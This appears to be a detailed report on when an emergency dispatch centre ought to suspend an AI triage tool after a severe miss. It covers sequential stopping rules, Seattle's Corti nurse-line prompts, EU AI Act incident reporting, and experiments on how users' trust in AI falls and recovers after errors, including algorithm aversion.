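Just after a death is a bad time to decide how many misses are too many. A centre can set the limit beforehand with a sequential test, which reassesses the evidence after every case. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War.

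Suppose the centre considers a miss rate of 0.5% acceptable and a rate of 2% unacceptable. After each emergency, it calculates how many times more likely the tool's record so far would be if the miss rate were 2% than if it were 0.5%. This ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 4, because 2% is four times 0.5%, and each emergency that the tool catches multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985. The centre suspends the tool if the ratio reaches 19 and clears it if the ratio falls to 1/19. With these limits, there is about a 5% chance of suspending an acceptable tool and about a 5% chance of clearing an unacceptable one (19 is 0.95/0.05).

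One miss can raise the ratio to at most 4, and two can raise it to at most 16, so neither reaches the 19 needed to suspend the tool. A third miss can raise it to 64, but each emergency the tool catches lowers it. The ratio is still at least 19 after three misses and up to 79 catches, so a third miss triggers a suspension if it comes by the 82nd emergency. A fourth miss triggers one if it comes by the 175th. If the tool has no misses, the test clears it after 194 emergencies, and monitoring can start again with the ratio at 1. Each restart brings another 5% risk of suspending an acceptable tool.

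A centre that handles 500 emergencies a year will reach 82 in about two months. The test needs about 200 emergencies on average to catch a tool with a 2% miss rate, and by then the tool will have missed about four patients. A centre that finds this too slow can choose lower limits, but it will then suspend good tools more often.

The test is much worse at finding blind spots, because it counts all misses together. Suppose 10 of the 500 emergencies each year are of one kind, and the tool misses 30% of those and 0.3% of the rest. It misses three of these 10 emergencies a year, but its overall miss rate is only 0.9%. At that rate, the tool would pass the test roughly 70% of the time.

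The centre therefore needs a second rule. On the first miss that fits a suspected blind spot on its list, it should stop accepting "not urgent" ratings for that kind of call the same day, then run the tool on old recordings. With a good tool, this rule would seldom cause an unnecessary stop. If the listed kinds make up a fifth of emergencies and the tool misses 0.3% of them, such a stop will happen about once every three years and affect only one kind of call. The centre should respond the same way to a blatant mistake, such as rating a patient with no pulse "not urgent", even if it isn't on the list, because an error on such an easy case is probably not due to chance.

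Waiting for a second accident before suspending a system can be dangerous. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software acted by itself, so it was not a decision-support tool, but regulators still had to decide whether to suspend its use after one severe error. The US regulator estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Two crashes were too few to calculate a precise accident rate, but the first had already revealed a mechanism that could cause another.

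Hospitals have also switched off decision-support tools for reasons other than a single severe error. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the alert began giving false warnings.

### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

In Seattle, experts have called for suspending a tool that nobody has publicly linked to a specific severe error. Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has analysed the fire department's 911 medical calls as they happen. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that when the software detects a call that seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange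 a virtual appointment, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an ambulance. But ambulances that nurses order are exempt from the city's time standards, and patients may wait hours for one.

These prompts can only lower a call's urgency, unlike those of a tool restricted to raising it. When a dispatcher follows a wrong prompt, a patient who needed an ambulance goes to the nurse line instead.

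The fire department points out that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September that calls are rising rapidly and that the department has a limited number of crews to send, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Beekman reports that the department introduced the software gradually, first using it only to check completed calls. The department says it has taken a conservative approach to using AI on live calls.

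The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line, a figure a spokesperson later corrected to 32%. The increase suggests that the prompts changed what dispatchers did, but it doesn't show whether the additional callers were safe to transfer. Sayre had also hoped dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that this hadn't happened. He still said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and proposed extending it to more serious calls.

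The argument for suspension starts with a 2019 memo in which a technology officer in the city government warned the fire department that AI could introduce or worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended precautions, including a plan for sharing details with the public, but her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and in November 2026 experts called on the department to stop using the tool until a public evaluation is complete, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews.

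There are technical reasons to take the warning about accents seriously. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, explains that speech software does not work equally well for people with different accents, ages and disabilities. A service can't be sure the software will work for all its callers unless it has tested it on all these groups. Corti also built the Copenhagen tool, whose misses often involved language barriers. That tool did a different job, but together these points could justify a prior of 5% or more for a blind spot in Seattle.

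Seattle has no record it could use to update such a prior. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Scoggins told the council a call is "out of our system" once dispatchers transfer it, and that tracking it is then up to AMR. In May, the department had no figures on whether the software improved outcomes for callers. No severe error is known, but the city has checked so few emergencies that the number to enter in the formula is close to zero.

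One death has been wrongly linked to the tool. Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit by her estate, which AMR settled in 2026. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the software to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. But Hogan called more than a year before the live prompts began. The prompts could not have contributed to her death, so it should not change anyone's estimate of how often they are wrong.

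Hogan's death is still relevant to how much harm a wrong prompt can do. If a patient wrongly sent to the nurse line may wait 10 hours, and the city neither tracks nor penalises the wait, then a wrong transfer does more harm than it would in a city with those checks. Councilmember Bob Kettle pointed out that Seattle cannot know whether Hogan's wait was unusual. He wants the city to track these waits and consider time standards for them, which some other cities with nurse lines already have. Such measures would make the prompts safer without any change to the software.

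The drawback of suspending the prompts is that some patients would presumably wait longer for an ambulance, because dispatchers would transfer fewer callers and send out more ambulances. But the department has published no estimate of how much waiting the prompts prevent, and nobody follows up the patients they might harm. On the present evidence, the case for hiding the prompts until the city can check the outcomes is stronger than the case for leaving them on, and extending them to more serious calls would be premature. Good results could reverse this conclusion, since it rests on the lack of measurement.

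The city could collect those results without switching the software off. It could run the software silently, or show the prompts on a random half of calls, as the Swedish researchers did with their ambulance mark, and then check what happened to the patients. If dispatchers transferred 300 patients after a prompt and none had an emergency, the share of emergencies among such patients would probably be below 1%, by the bound used earlier for clean tests. To be as sure about callers with strong accents, the city would need 300 of those callers. Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington is evaluating the programme, but they did not immediately give details.

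The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of a different Corti product, which transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews tell patients about the software, patients can refuse it, and crews correct the transcript before they copy anything into the medical record. Callers to 911 got no such notice about the live prompts, although a wrong prompt could delay an ambulance.

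### Duties to report serious incidents

One centre may never see enough cases to identify a rare blind spot. If it gets two calls a year of a kind that the tool misses 30% of the time, it can expect a miss about every 20 months, and its staff may not connect one with the next. Fifty such centres with the same software would get 100 of these calls a year and about 30 misses, but that helps only if somebody collects the reports from all of them.

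The European Union's AI Act will require such reporting for many emergency tools. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including classifying emergency calls, prioritising dispatch and triaging emergency patients. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to believe the system poses a serious risk to health or safety.

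An EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

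Whether the reporting duty applies in the meantime is less clear. The new date applies to chapter III, sections 1 to 3, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That chapter contains the duty to suspend a risky system, but not the reporting duty, which is in Article 73. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in section 1, so the reporting duty probably has little effect on dispatch tools before December 2027.

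In the United States, medical device manufacturers generally must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days, and hospitals must report deaths within 10 working days. These rules cover software only if it counts as a medical device, and a tool that suggests where to route a call may not.

Reports are much more useful when they include the number of similar calls the tool handled. Thirty misses in 100 calls would mean a blind spot, while 30 in 10,000 would be a miss rate of 0.3%. A regulator who receives only the 30 reports can't distinguish between these cases. Centres can supply the number of calls if they log every rating by type of call, and they need the same log for their own stopping rules.

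## Foreseeing how users' trust falls and recovers after an error

The dispatchers on the next shift will decide for themselves how much to trust the tool, whatever the medical director decides about it. They may become wary only of its ratings for calls with a language barrier, as the evidence warrants, or they may doubt every rating, or trust the tool as much as before. To plan for this, the director needs to know how far trust usually falls after a severe error and how long it stays low when nobody apologises or explains.

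### Severe errors compared with mild ones

To isolate the effect of severity, an experiment has to keep the tool's accuracy the same and vary only how bad its mistakes are. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 364 people online. In half the conditions, participants were asked to imagine they were military operators looking for threats, and in the other half, that they were moderating social media for teenagers. Each participant saw 14 images with the AI's classification, said whether they agreed, and then learned the right answer.

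Except in the control conditions, the AI made one mistake in 14 images, always a false alarm. The mistake was severe or mild, according to ratings that 117 other people had given the images beforehand. It came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between. Two settings, two levels of severity and four timings (including "never") made 16 conditions of about 23 people each. Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on 12 items scored from 1 to 5.

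| Average trust | Mistake first | Mistake at random | Mistake last | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe conditions | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild conditions | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Freel and colleagues report average trust of 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones, a significant difference. These averages appear to include the control groups, who saw no mistakes. Without the control groups, the averages are 2.92 and 3.27, if the groups were about equal in size. The two control groups together averaged about 3.33, so mild mistakes hardly lowered trust. The control groups differed by 0.14, which gives an idea of how much these averages vary for reasons other than mistakes.

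Trust fell most clearly in the military setting, where it was 0.85 points lower after a severe final mistake than after no mistake. In the social-media setting it was 0.55 points lower, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The effect of severity did not differ significantly between the two settings (p = 0.35), so the experiment does not show whether people forgive severe errors more readily when less is at stake.

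Some loss of trust after a severe error is reasonable even if the tool's accuracy is unchanged. A tool is less worth depending on when its mistakes do more harm, which is also why the centre weights a miss by c. Three of the 12 trust items were also about danger, for example whether using the AI was risky. Someone who agrees that it is risky after seeing a severe mistake has learned something true about the tool. The timing effect is harder to justify, because one mistake in 14 gives the same estimated error rate wherever it falls, unless there is reason to think the AI has recently got worse.

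The severity of a robot's mistakes also affected what people chose to do in an imagined emergency. Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, showed online participants a story in which a household robot did ten tasks before a fire broke out in the kitchen. In four of the five conditions the robot got six of the tasks wrong, with mistakes ranging from picking the wrong puzzle piece to putting a phone in the toaster to charge it. Among the 154 people who had paid attention, most who saw six mild mistakes chose to fight the fire with the robot, while most who saw six severe ones did not trust it to help. When the robot made both mild and severe mistakes, their order made no significant difference.

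The robot in the experiment was wrong six times out of ten, unlike a dispatch tool with a good record. Its severe mistakes also revealed more about its abilities than its mild ones did. When it put a phone in a toaster, it showed that it didn't recognise a fire hazard, so people had good reason to keep it away from a fire. The experiment therefore can't separate people's reaction to the harm from a sensible inference about the robot's abilities.

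### Errors at the beginning and at the end

Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust when a severe mistake came last. Ebinger and colleagues found no effect of timing in a driving experiment where an automated car twice swerved hard towards the next lane. Half of the 40 drivers experienced the swerves early in a drive of about 15 minutes, and the other half experienced them late. Trust ratings taken just before and just after the swerves fell by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group. With 20 drivers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall about 12 percentage points larger in the early group to one about 19 points larger in the late group, so a moderate effect of timing remains possible.

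The two results are fairly easy to reconcile because Freel and colleagues asked about trust once, while Ebinger and colleagues asked eight times during each drive. Suppose trust in a tool starts at 5, drops by 2 points after any error, and then regains half a point with each further rating until it is back at 5. The next table shows two users' trust over ten ratings.

| | Ratings | Drop after the error | Last rating | Average |
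|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error after the 2nd rating | 5, 5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Error after the 8th rating | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.65 |

Both users react in the same way, but a researcher who looks only at the last rating will conclude that late errors do more damage, while one who averages all the ratings will conclude that early errors do. Ebinger and colleagues describe two earlier studies that disagreed in this way. One used a questionnaire at the end and found late failures worse, and the other added up changes in trust along the way and found early failures worse.

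Unfinished recovery could also explain the pattern in the image experiment. Participants who saw a severe mistake on the first image then saw 13 correct classifications, and their final trust was 0.26 points higher than that of participants who saw the mistake last. If both groups initially lost the same amount of trust, the first group regained about two-fifths of it over those 13 images. Freel and colleagues also point out that a late mistake leaves less opportunity to repair trust, but they think the main cause is probably recency bias, the tendency to give the latest event too much weight. To test the two explanations, researchers could measure the late-error group's trust again a day later, without letting them use the AI in between. Trust should rise if participants had only temporarily given the last image too much weight, but stay low if they need to see the AI succeed before trusting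 it again.

The timing of an error matters for planning. An error early in a flood does most of its harm during that flood, because trust falls while dispatchers still have hundreds of ratings to accept or reject. If the error comes at the end of a crisis, the loss of trust carries over to the next one. Dispatchers can see the tool do well on ordinary calls the next day, but an incident commander may not use an evacuation tool again for a year. The commander would then start the next fire with trust near its lowest point, and the single final rating in the image experiment is the better guide to that situation. Suspending a tool also delays the recovery of trust, because nobody sees it succeed while it is off.

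### How trust recovers without help

Trust recovered quickly in the driving simulator. Ebinger and colleagues measured the recovery in the 20 drivers who experienced the failures early, since the others had too little road left for it to be tracked. Trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it continued to rise over the next two ratings. When the car began to swerve, drivers looked up from the video they were watching. They went back to it as soon as the failure ended, so their monitoring returned to normal before their trust did.

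Ebinger and colleagues treat this as healthy recalibration and note that a driver who distrusts a working system loses its benefits. But nobody had explained to the drivers why the car swerved or told them it had been fixed. Judging by the number of failures so far, a driver would have expected two more on the next drive of the same length, which is far too many for a car. Full recovery returns trust to its earlier level, which may be too high for a system with an unexplained fault. A medical director who sees trust scores climb back within a week can't tell from them whether the language blind spot is still there.

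The same drivers did respond to risk. Earlier in the session, each had completed a low-risk drive in sunshine and then a high-risk drive with heavy rain, poor visibility and the threat of losing half their pay. Trust averaged 5.72 out of 7 in the first drive and 3.77 in the second. Drivers took manual control an average of 1.32 times in the low-risk drive and 3.32 times in the high-risk one, and the share of time they spent watching the video fell from 42% to 27%. The high-risk drive also included four slight swerves, so the drivers may have been reacting partly to the car's worse driving. If the result carries over to emergency work, people will trust a tool less during a disaster than on an ordinary shift, even before it makes any mistake.

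Trust also recovered quickly in a more deliberate task. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice. Participants reported less trust after both early and late errors, but their trust soon recovered. An early error also made them follow the AI's advice less. After a late error, when they had already seen the AI do well, they followed its advice about as much as before.

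Very few studies follow people for longer than an hour. In an exploratory study, *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues invited six people to a house with a robot twice a week for three weeks. The robot made severe errors, such as leaving the gas on, on either the first day or the last. When a simulated fire broke out in the garage at the end, two of the three people who saw the errors late trusted the robot to deal with it, and none of the three who saw them early did. This fits the idea that a history of good performance protects trust, but six people are far too few to establish it.

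### Misses, false alarms and confident mistakes

The image experiment included only false alarms, whereas dispatch centres fear misses most. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), earlier studies often found that false alarms damaged trust and performance more than misses did. But most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, in which people may not notice the machine's misses. When Madhavan and colleagues (2006) made both kinds of error easy to see, the effects on trust were similar.

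Ambulance crews tell dispatchers about needless journeys within the hour, but dispatchers may never learn of a heart attack that the AI tool missed. Dispatchers' everyday trust in the tool therefore probably depends mostly on its false alarms. Earlier studies found that misses damage trust less than false alarms do, but that is no reason to expect the same on the few occasions when the whole centre learns of a miss.

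A single trust score can also hide which behaviour has changed. Researchers who study alarms distinguish between acting on an alarm (compliance) and treating silence as a sign of safety. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends measuring these behaviours separately instead of inferring them from an attitude. A known miss is a reason to double-check "not urgent" ratings, but it isn't evidence against the "urgent" ones. In the 10,000-call example, the tool correctly rates 460 emergencies "urgent". If dispatchers trusted the tool less in general and rejected just 5% of those ratings, they would add 23 missed emergencies to the tool's own 40. The director should therefore separately track how often dispatchers upgrade and downgrade the tool's ratings after an error.

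Some tools display how confident they are, and a wrong answer given with high confidence can do lasting damage to trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues tested this in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), using a betting game of 60 questions. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then found out whether it was. One group saw only answers whose confidence was a fair guide to accuracy. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more whose confidence was again a fair guide.

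The first group bet about 7 cents on average and the second about 5. The second group also earned less per question after the five bad answers, 4.0 cents compared with 5.2. Answers that were right but carried low confidence hurt trust less. In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets afterwards | Average bet after question 40 |
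|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 (not significant) | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.8 cents |

By the last 20 questions, people who had seen the AI give five bad answers were 90% accurate at judging whether it was right, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they still staked less money on it.

Much of this apparent overreaction may be justified. Under the simulation's rules, a participant in the five-error group would see about 14 right answers with confidence above 70% over the whole game, along with the five wrong ones, so about a quarter of the AI's most confident answers were wrong. Participants didn't know that the researchers had planted the five errors in a block and would plant no more, so they had good reason to remain wary of high confidence.

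The row with one bad answer is the most relevant to a dispatch centre, and the effect there was small and uncertain. A fatal miss may well have a larger effect, because the bets were worth a few cents and wrong answers to made-up questions harmed nobody. But the result does not support the common claim that a single confident mistake destroys trust.

### Whether severity changes behaviour or only ratings

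The image experiment shows that an error's severity changes trust ratings, and the kitchen-fire story shows that it can change an imagined choice. Neither shows that trained staff follow fewer recommendations after a severe error than after a mild one, and trust ratings are a poor substitute for that evidence. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found a correlation of 0.45 between people's trust in an automated aid and how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in behaviour.

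Behaviour may also change less than trust ratings do. Klingbeil and colleagues' participants kept following bad advice after their trust had fallen, and so did people judging legal cases once the AI had built up a good record. Freel and colleagues cite an older finding, reported by Parasuraman and Riley, that people continued to rely on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. The online maze study is a partial exception, because about half the people whose robot guide had failed to get them out in time refused to use it again. However, the study compared that robot with one that made no mistake, not one that made a mild mistake.

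Judging from these experiments, a severe error by a dispatch centre's tool is more likely to change what dispatchers say about it than how they use its next rating. This is a guess, because none of the experiments studied dispatchers. It suggests that the director should check override logs before she takes low trust in a staff survey to mean that dispatchers have become careful, or high trust to mean that they are following every rating again.

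### Surprise and the vividness of harm

Ebinger and colleagues explain the sudden fall in trust with mental models, people's understanding of what a system does and why. Trust drops when an unexpected failure contradicts this understanding, and it recovers more slowly because people first have to revise their understanding to account for the failure. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a related idea, the "perfect automation" schema. People who expect a machine to be flawless may react disproportionately to its errors and underestimate how reliable it is.

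If trust falls because errors surprise users, experienced users should react less, since they understand the system better. Ebinger and colleagues predicted this but did not find it. The first error should also reduce trust more than later ones, because users no longer expect perfection by the third or fourth. In the betting game, one confidently wrong answer lowered bets by 0.5 cents and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. The first therefore had a somewhat larger effect than the average of the five, but the estimate for one answer is too uncertain to confirm that first errors do more damage.

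In a more direct test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how surprising the errors were. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, which a person could draw easily, and others saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

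Bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were not significantly lower after failures on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) than after failures on hard ones (25 cents), although the researchers had expected easy failures to lower bids further because they are more surprising and make the tool harder to predict. Easy failures did significantly worsen people's stated expectations of how well AI would perform for them, so ratings again changed more clearly than behaviour. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's error rate before they bid, and that number may have mattered more to them than which diagrams the tool had failed on. Dispatchers seldom have such a summary, so surprising errors could affect them more.

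The bids also responded only weakly to the number of errors. For someone who expects to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration, the chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. This value falls by 20 cents, but actual bids fell by 6. Part of the gap may be because participants had to write their own instructions and doubted they could do it well. Still, Anthis and colleagues found no sign that people abandon a tool after a few errors.

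Vividness is another possible explanation. A dispatcher who has heard a recording of the heart-attack patient's husband may find it easy to imagine the next such call and so believe it more likely than it is. In the image experiment, severe mistakes lowered trust and mild ones did not, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with people correctly noticing that the AI's errors can be serious. A clean test would keep the error the same and change only the outcome, for instance by telling half the participants that a patient wrongly rated "not urgent" survived and the other half that the patient died. Because the outcome is not evidence about the tool's miss rate, any difference in how often participants expect it to miss again would be a reaction to the harm alone. None of the experiments described here did this.

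### Learning about rare errors from experience

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who sample outcomes for themselves tend to choose as if rare events were less likely than they are, whereas people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely. People who sample do this partly because a small sample usually contains no rare event, and partly because they give extra weight to the most recent outcomes.

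When a tool makes one severe error in every 20,000 ratings, most dispatchers go years without seeing one, and fading memory further distorts their sense of how often such errors happen. If each dispatcher judges the tool by the last 200 ratings she saw, about five weeks' work, their estimates will average out to the true rate, but at any time about 99% of dispatchers will put the rate at zero and the other 1% will put it at 1 in 200, a hundred times too high.

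These beliefs would distort how much evidence dispatchers demand before overruling a "not urgent" rating. If one miss is as bad as 50 needless dispatches, and the true chance of a miss is 1 in 20,000, a dispatcher should overrule only if what she hears is about 400 times as common in missed emergencies as in correctly cleared calls. A dispatcher who believes the chance is 1 in 200 will overrule when it is only four times as common, and so will send ambulances because of slight doubts. One who believes the chance is zero will never overrule. The theory therefore predicts that dispatchers will be too trusting before the first severe error, too cautious just after it, and too trusting again as the memory fades.

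*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) provides some evidence of how people react just after an error. People trusted an AI more over time as they saw that it usually did well. But when following it had given them a worse answer than their own, they trusted it less on the next task. Their performance also dropped, because the AI was better than they were on average and they relied on it less. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and the errors were not rare or dangerous. The closest evidence for complacency before an error is the visual-search research, in which people looked less carefully when targets were rare.

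A dispatch centre could test the whole prediction in a simulator. Dispatchers would handle several hundred routine calls, and half the dispatchers would encounter one severe error by the tool late in the series. The software would record how often they asked an extra question before accepting the tool's rating of "not urgent". If the theory is right, dispatchers should ask fewer extra questions the longer the tool goes without an error, ask many more after the error, and then gradually ask fewer again without any new information about the tool. The centre should place the error on a call with a language barrier and compare later calls with and without one. An increase in extra questions only on calls with a language barrier would mean that dispatchers had drawn the right lesson, while an equal increase on all calls would mean that they now trusted the tool less than it deserved on the other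 calls.

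## Checking whether the tool is judged more harshly than a person

If a dispatcher had missed the heart attack without the software, the centre would probably review the call with her and let her keep working. If it would drop the tool for the same miss, it may be holding software to a stricter standard than people. Dropping the tool will harm patients if staff miss more emergencies without it.

### The experiments behind algorithm aversion

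Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people to test whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes makes people less willing to use it. In three experiments, participants acted as admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

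In four of the experiments, participants were randomly assigned to see how the model's forecasts turned out, how a human's forecasts turned out, both, or neither. In experiment 2, everyone saw both. The human forecaster was the participant, except in experiment 4, where it was an earlier participant. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's next forecasts would determine their bonus, which could reach $10 in the laboratory and $1 online.

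| Experiment | People | Forecast | How much larger the human's error was | Share of those who saw both for whom the model did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | 15% | 68% |
| 2 | 206 | Students | 29% | 80% |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | 97% | 93% |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 354 | Students | 15% | 67% |

Of the people who saw both the model and the human perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Even people who had watched it beat the human were less likely to bet on it, although this difference was not significant in experiment 3a. Seeing the human's mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

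Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. In experiment 1, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform, and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.5 to 2.7 whatever they had seen. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it, but many still did. In experiment 3b, 795 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Among them, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

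Part of the loss of confidence was justified. In experiment 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected 16. Their expectation for the human was lower by about the same proportion. They expected 9 exact forecasts, compared with 17 among people who had seen none, and the human got 2.

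Participants' estimates of the average error are better evidence of a double standard. In experiment 3b, people who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own results thought the model was wrong by 6.5 ranks on average, although it had been wrong by only 4.4 in the forecasts they saw. They correctly put their own average error at 8.3 ranks, so they still believed the model was better.

None of these experiments included a severe error. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, most of them wrong by some amount, and a bad forecast cost them at most a dollar. This is different from using a tool that gives good advice for months and then misses a heart attack.

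### Whether choosing the human is irrational

The argument that these participants were irrational is that they chose the human even after seeing that the model was better. This assumes that average performance is all that matters to the user. The bonuses made that roughly true in the experiments, but it may be false when some errors are severe.

In the 10,000-call example, the tool is more accurate than the staff, but the staff's errors do less total harm if one miss is worse than about 51 false alarms. A director who considers a miss as bad as 60 false alarms and chooses the staff shows algorithm aversion by the usual definition, but she isn't making a mistake. Rejecting a tool that made both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the staff would be a mistake, because that tool would do less harm however she weighed the two kinds of error.

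In experiment 1, about a third of the people who compared themselves with the model had outperformed it over 15 forecasts. The premise that the user has seen the model do better was false for them, and their own evidence favoured betting on themselves. Dispatchers have even less evidence for comparing themselves with a tool. If a tool misses 8% of emergencies and the staff miss 5%, it would take about 1,050 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that their errors are independent. The centre handles about that many in two years, and somebody would have to check the outcome of every one.

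Participants also had to choose either the model or the human for all the forecasts that counted. A dispatcher decides on every call, so she can distrust the tool on only one kind of call. If, after the missed heart attack, she stops accepting its "not urgent" ratings for callers with a language barrier, she is choosing a human over an algorithm because she saw it err. She is right to do so, because the miss pointed to a weakness on those calls.

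The same error can also call for different responses depending on whether the tool or a dispatcher makes it. Suppose a centre handles 50 emergencies a year with a language barrier. If the tool rates every call and misses 30% of these emergencies, it misses 15 a year. If one of five dispatchers has the same weakness, she misses about 3, because her colleagues take the other calls. A centre can therefore reasonably investigate a tool's miss more urgently than a dispatcher's, but this difference doesn't justify replacing the tool with people who miss more emergencies in total.

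### Blatant mistakes

People may react more to how obvious a mistake is than to whether a person or an algorithm made it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) tested this in four experiments, defining a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise.

In the first experiment, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise. The second experiment used a predictive model for estimating quantities, and the fourth used a large language model for a reasoning task. In both, blatant mistakes put participants off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to spot, and participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. The third experiment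 repeated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion to algorithms in that study too.

These results challenge the idea that people are especially unforgiving towards machines. They may conflict less with Dietvorst and colleagues' results than they appear to, because in most of those older experiments the human forecaster was the participant, and people seldom find their own forecasts absurd. In experiment 4, where the forecaster was someone else, confidence in that person was lower among people who had seen only that person's forecasts (an average of 2.79) than among people who had seen no forecasts (3.11). However, Müller-Trede and colleagues' conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so people may still have judged the algorithm somewhat more harshly.

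Mistakes can be blatant, severe or both. Rating a patient with no pulse "not urgent" is both. Missing a heart attack in a woman who only feels weak and sick is severe but not blatant, since a trained nurse might miss it too. Sending an ambulance to a man who has locked himself out of his flat is blatant, but on a quiet night it does little harm. If people lose trust because a mistake is obvious, dispatchers could stop trusting the tool after it sends an ambulance to the locked-out man but keep trusting it after it misses the heart attack.

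Whether it makes sense to avoid the tool after an obvious mistake depends on what the mistake reveals. A person who gets an easy case wrong usually does badly on hard ones, but software can fail at something a child could do and still outperform experts on difficult cases. One absurd answer is therefore weaker evidence about software's general ability than about a person's, though it is still good evidence that the software has a problem with that kind of case.

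### How common aversion is, and whether it is shrinking

People sometimes prefer the algorithm. In experiments published in 2019, lay people changed their estimates more when they believed advice came from an algorithm than when they believed the same advice came from a person. The researchers called this "algorithm appreciation". It weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, which is closer to a dispatcher's situation.

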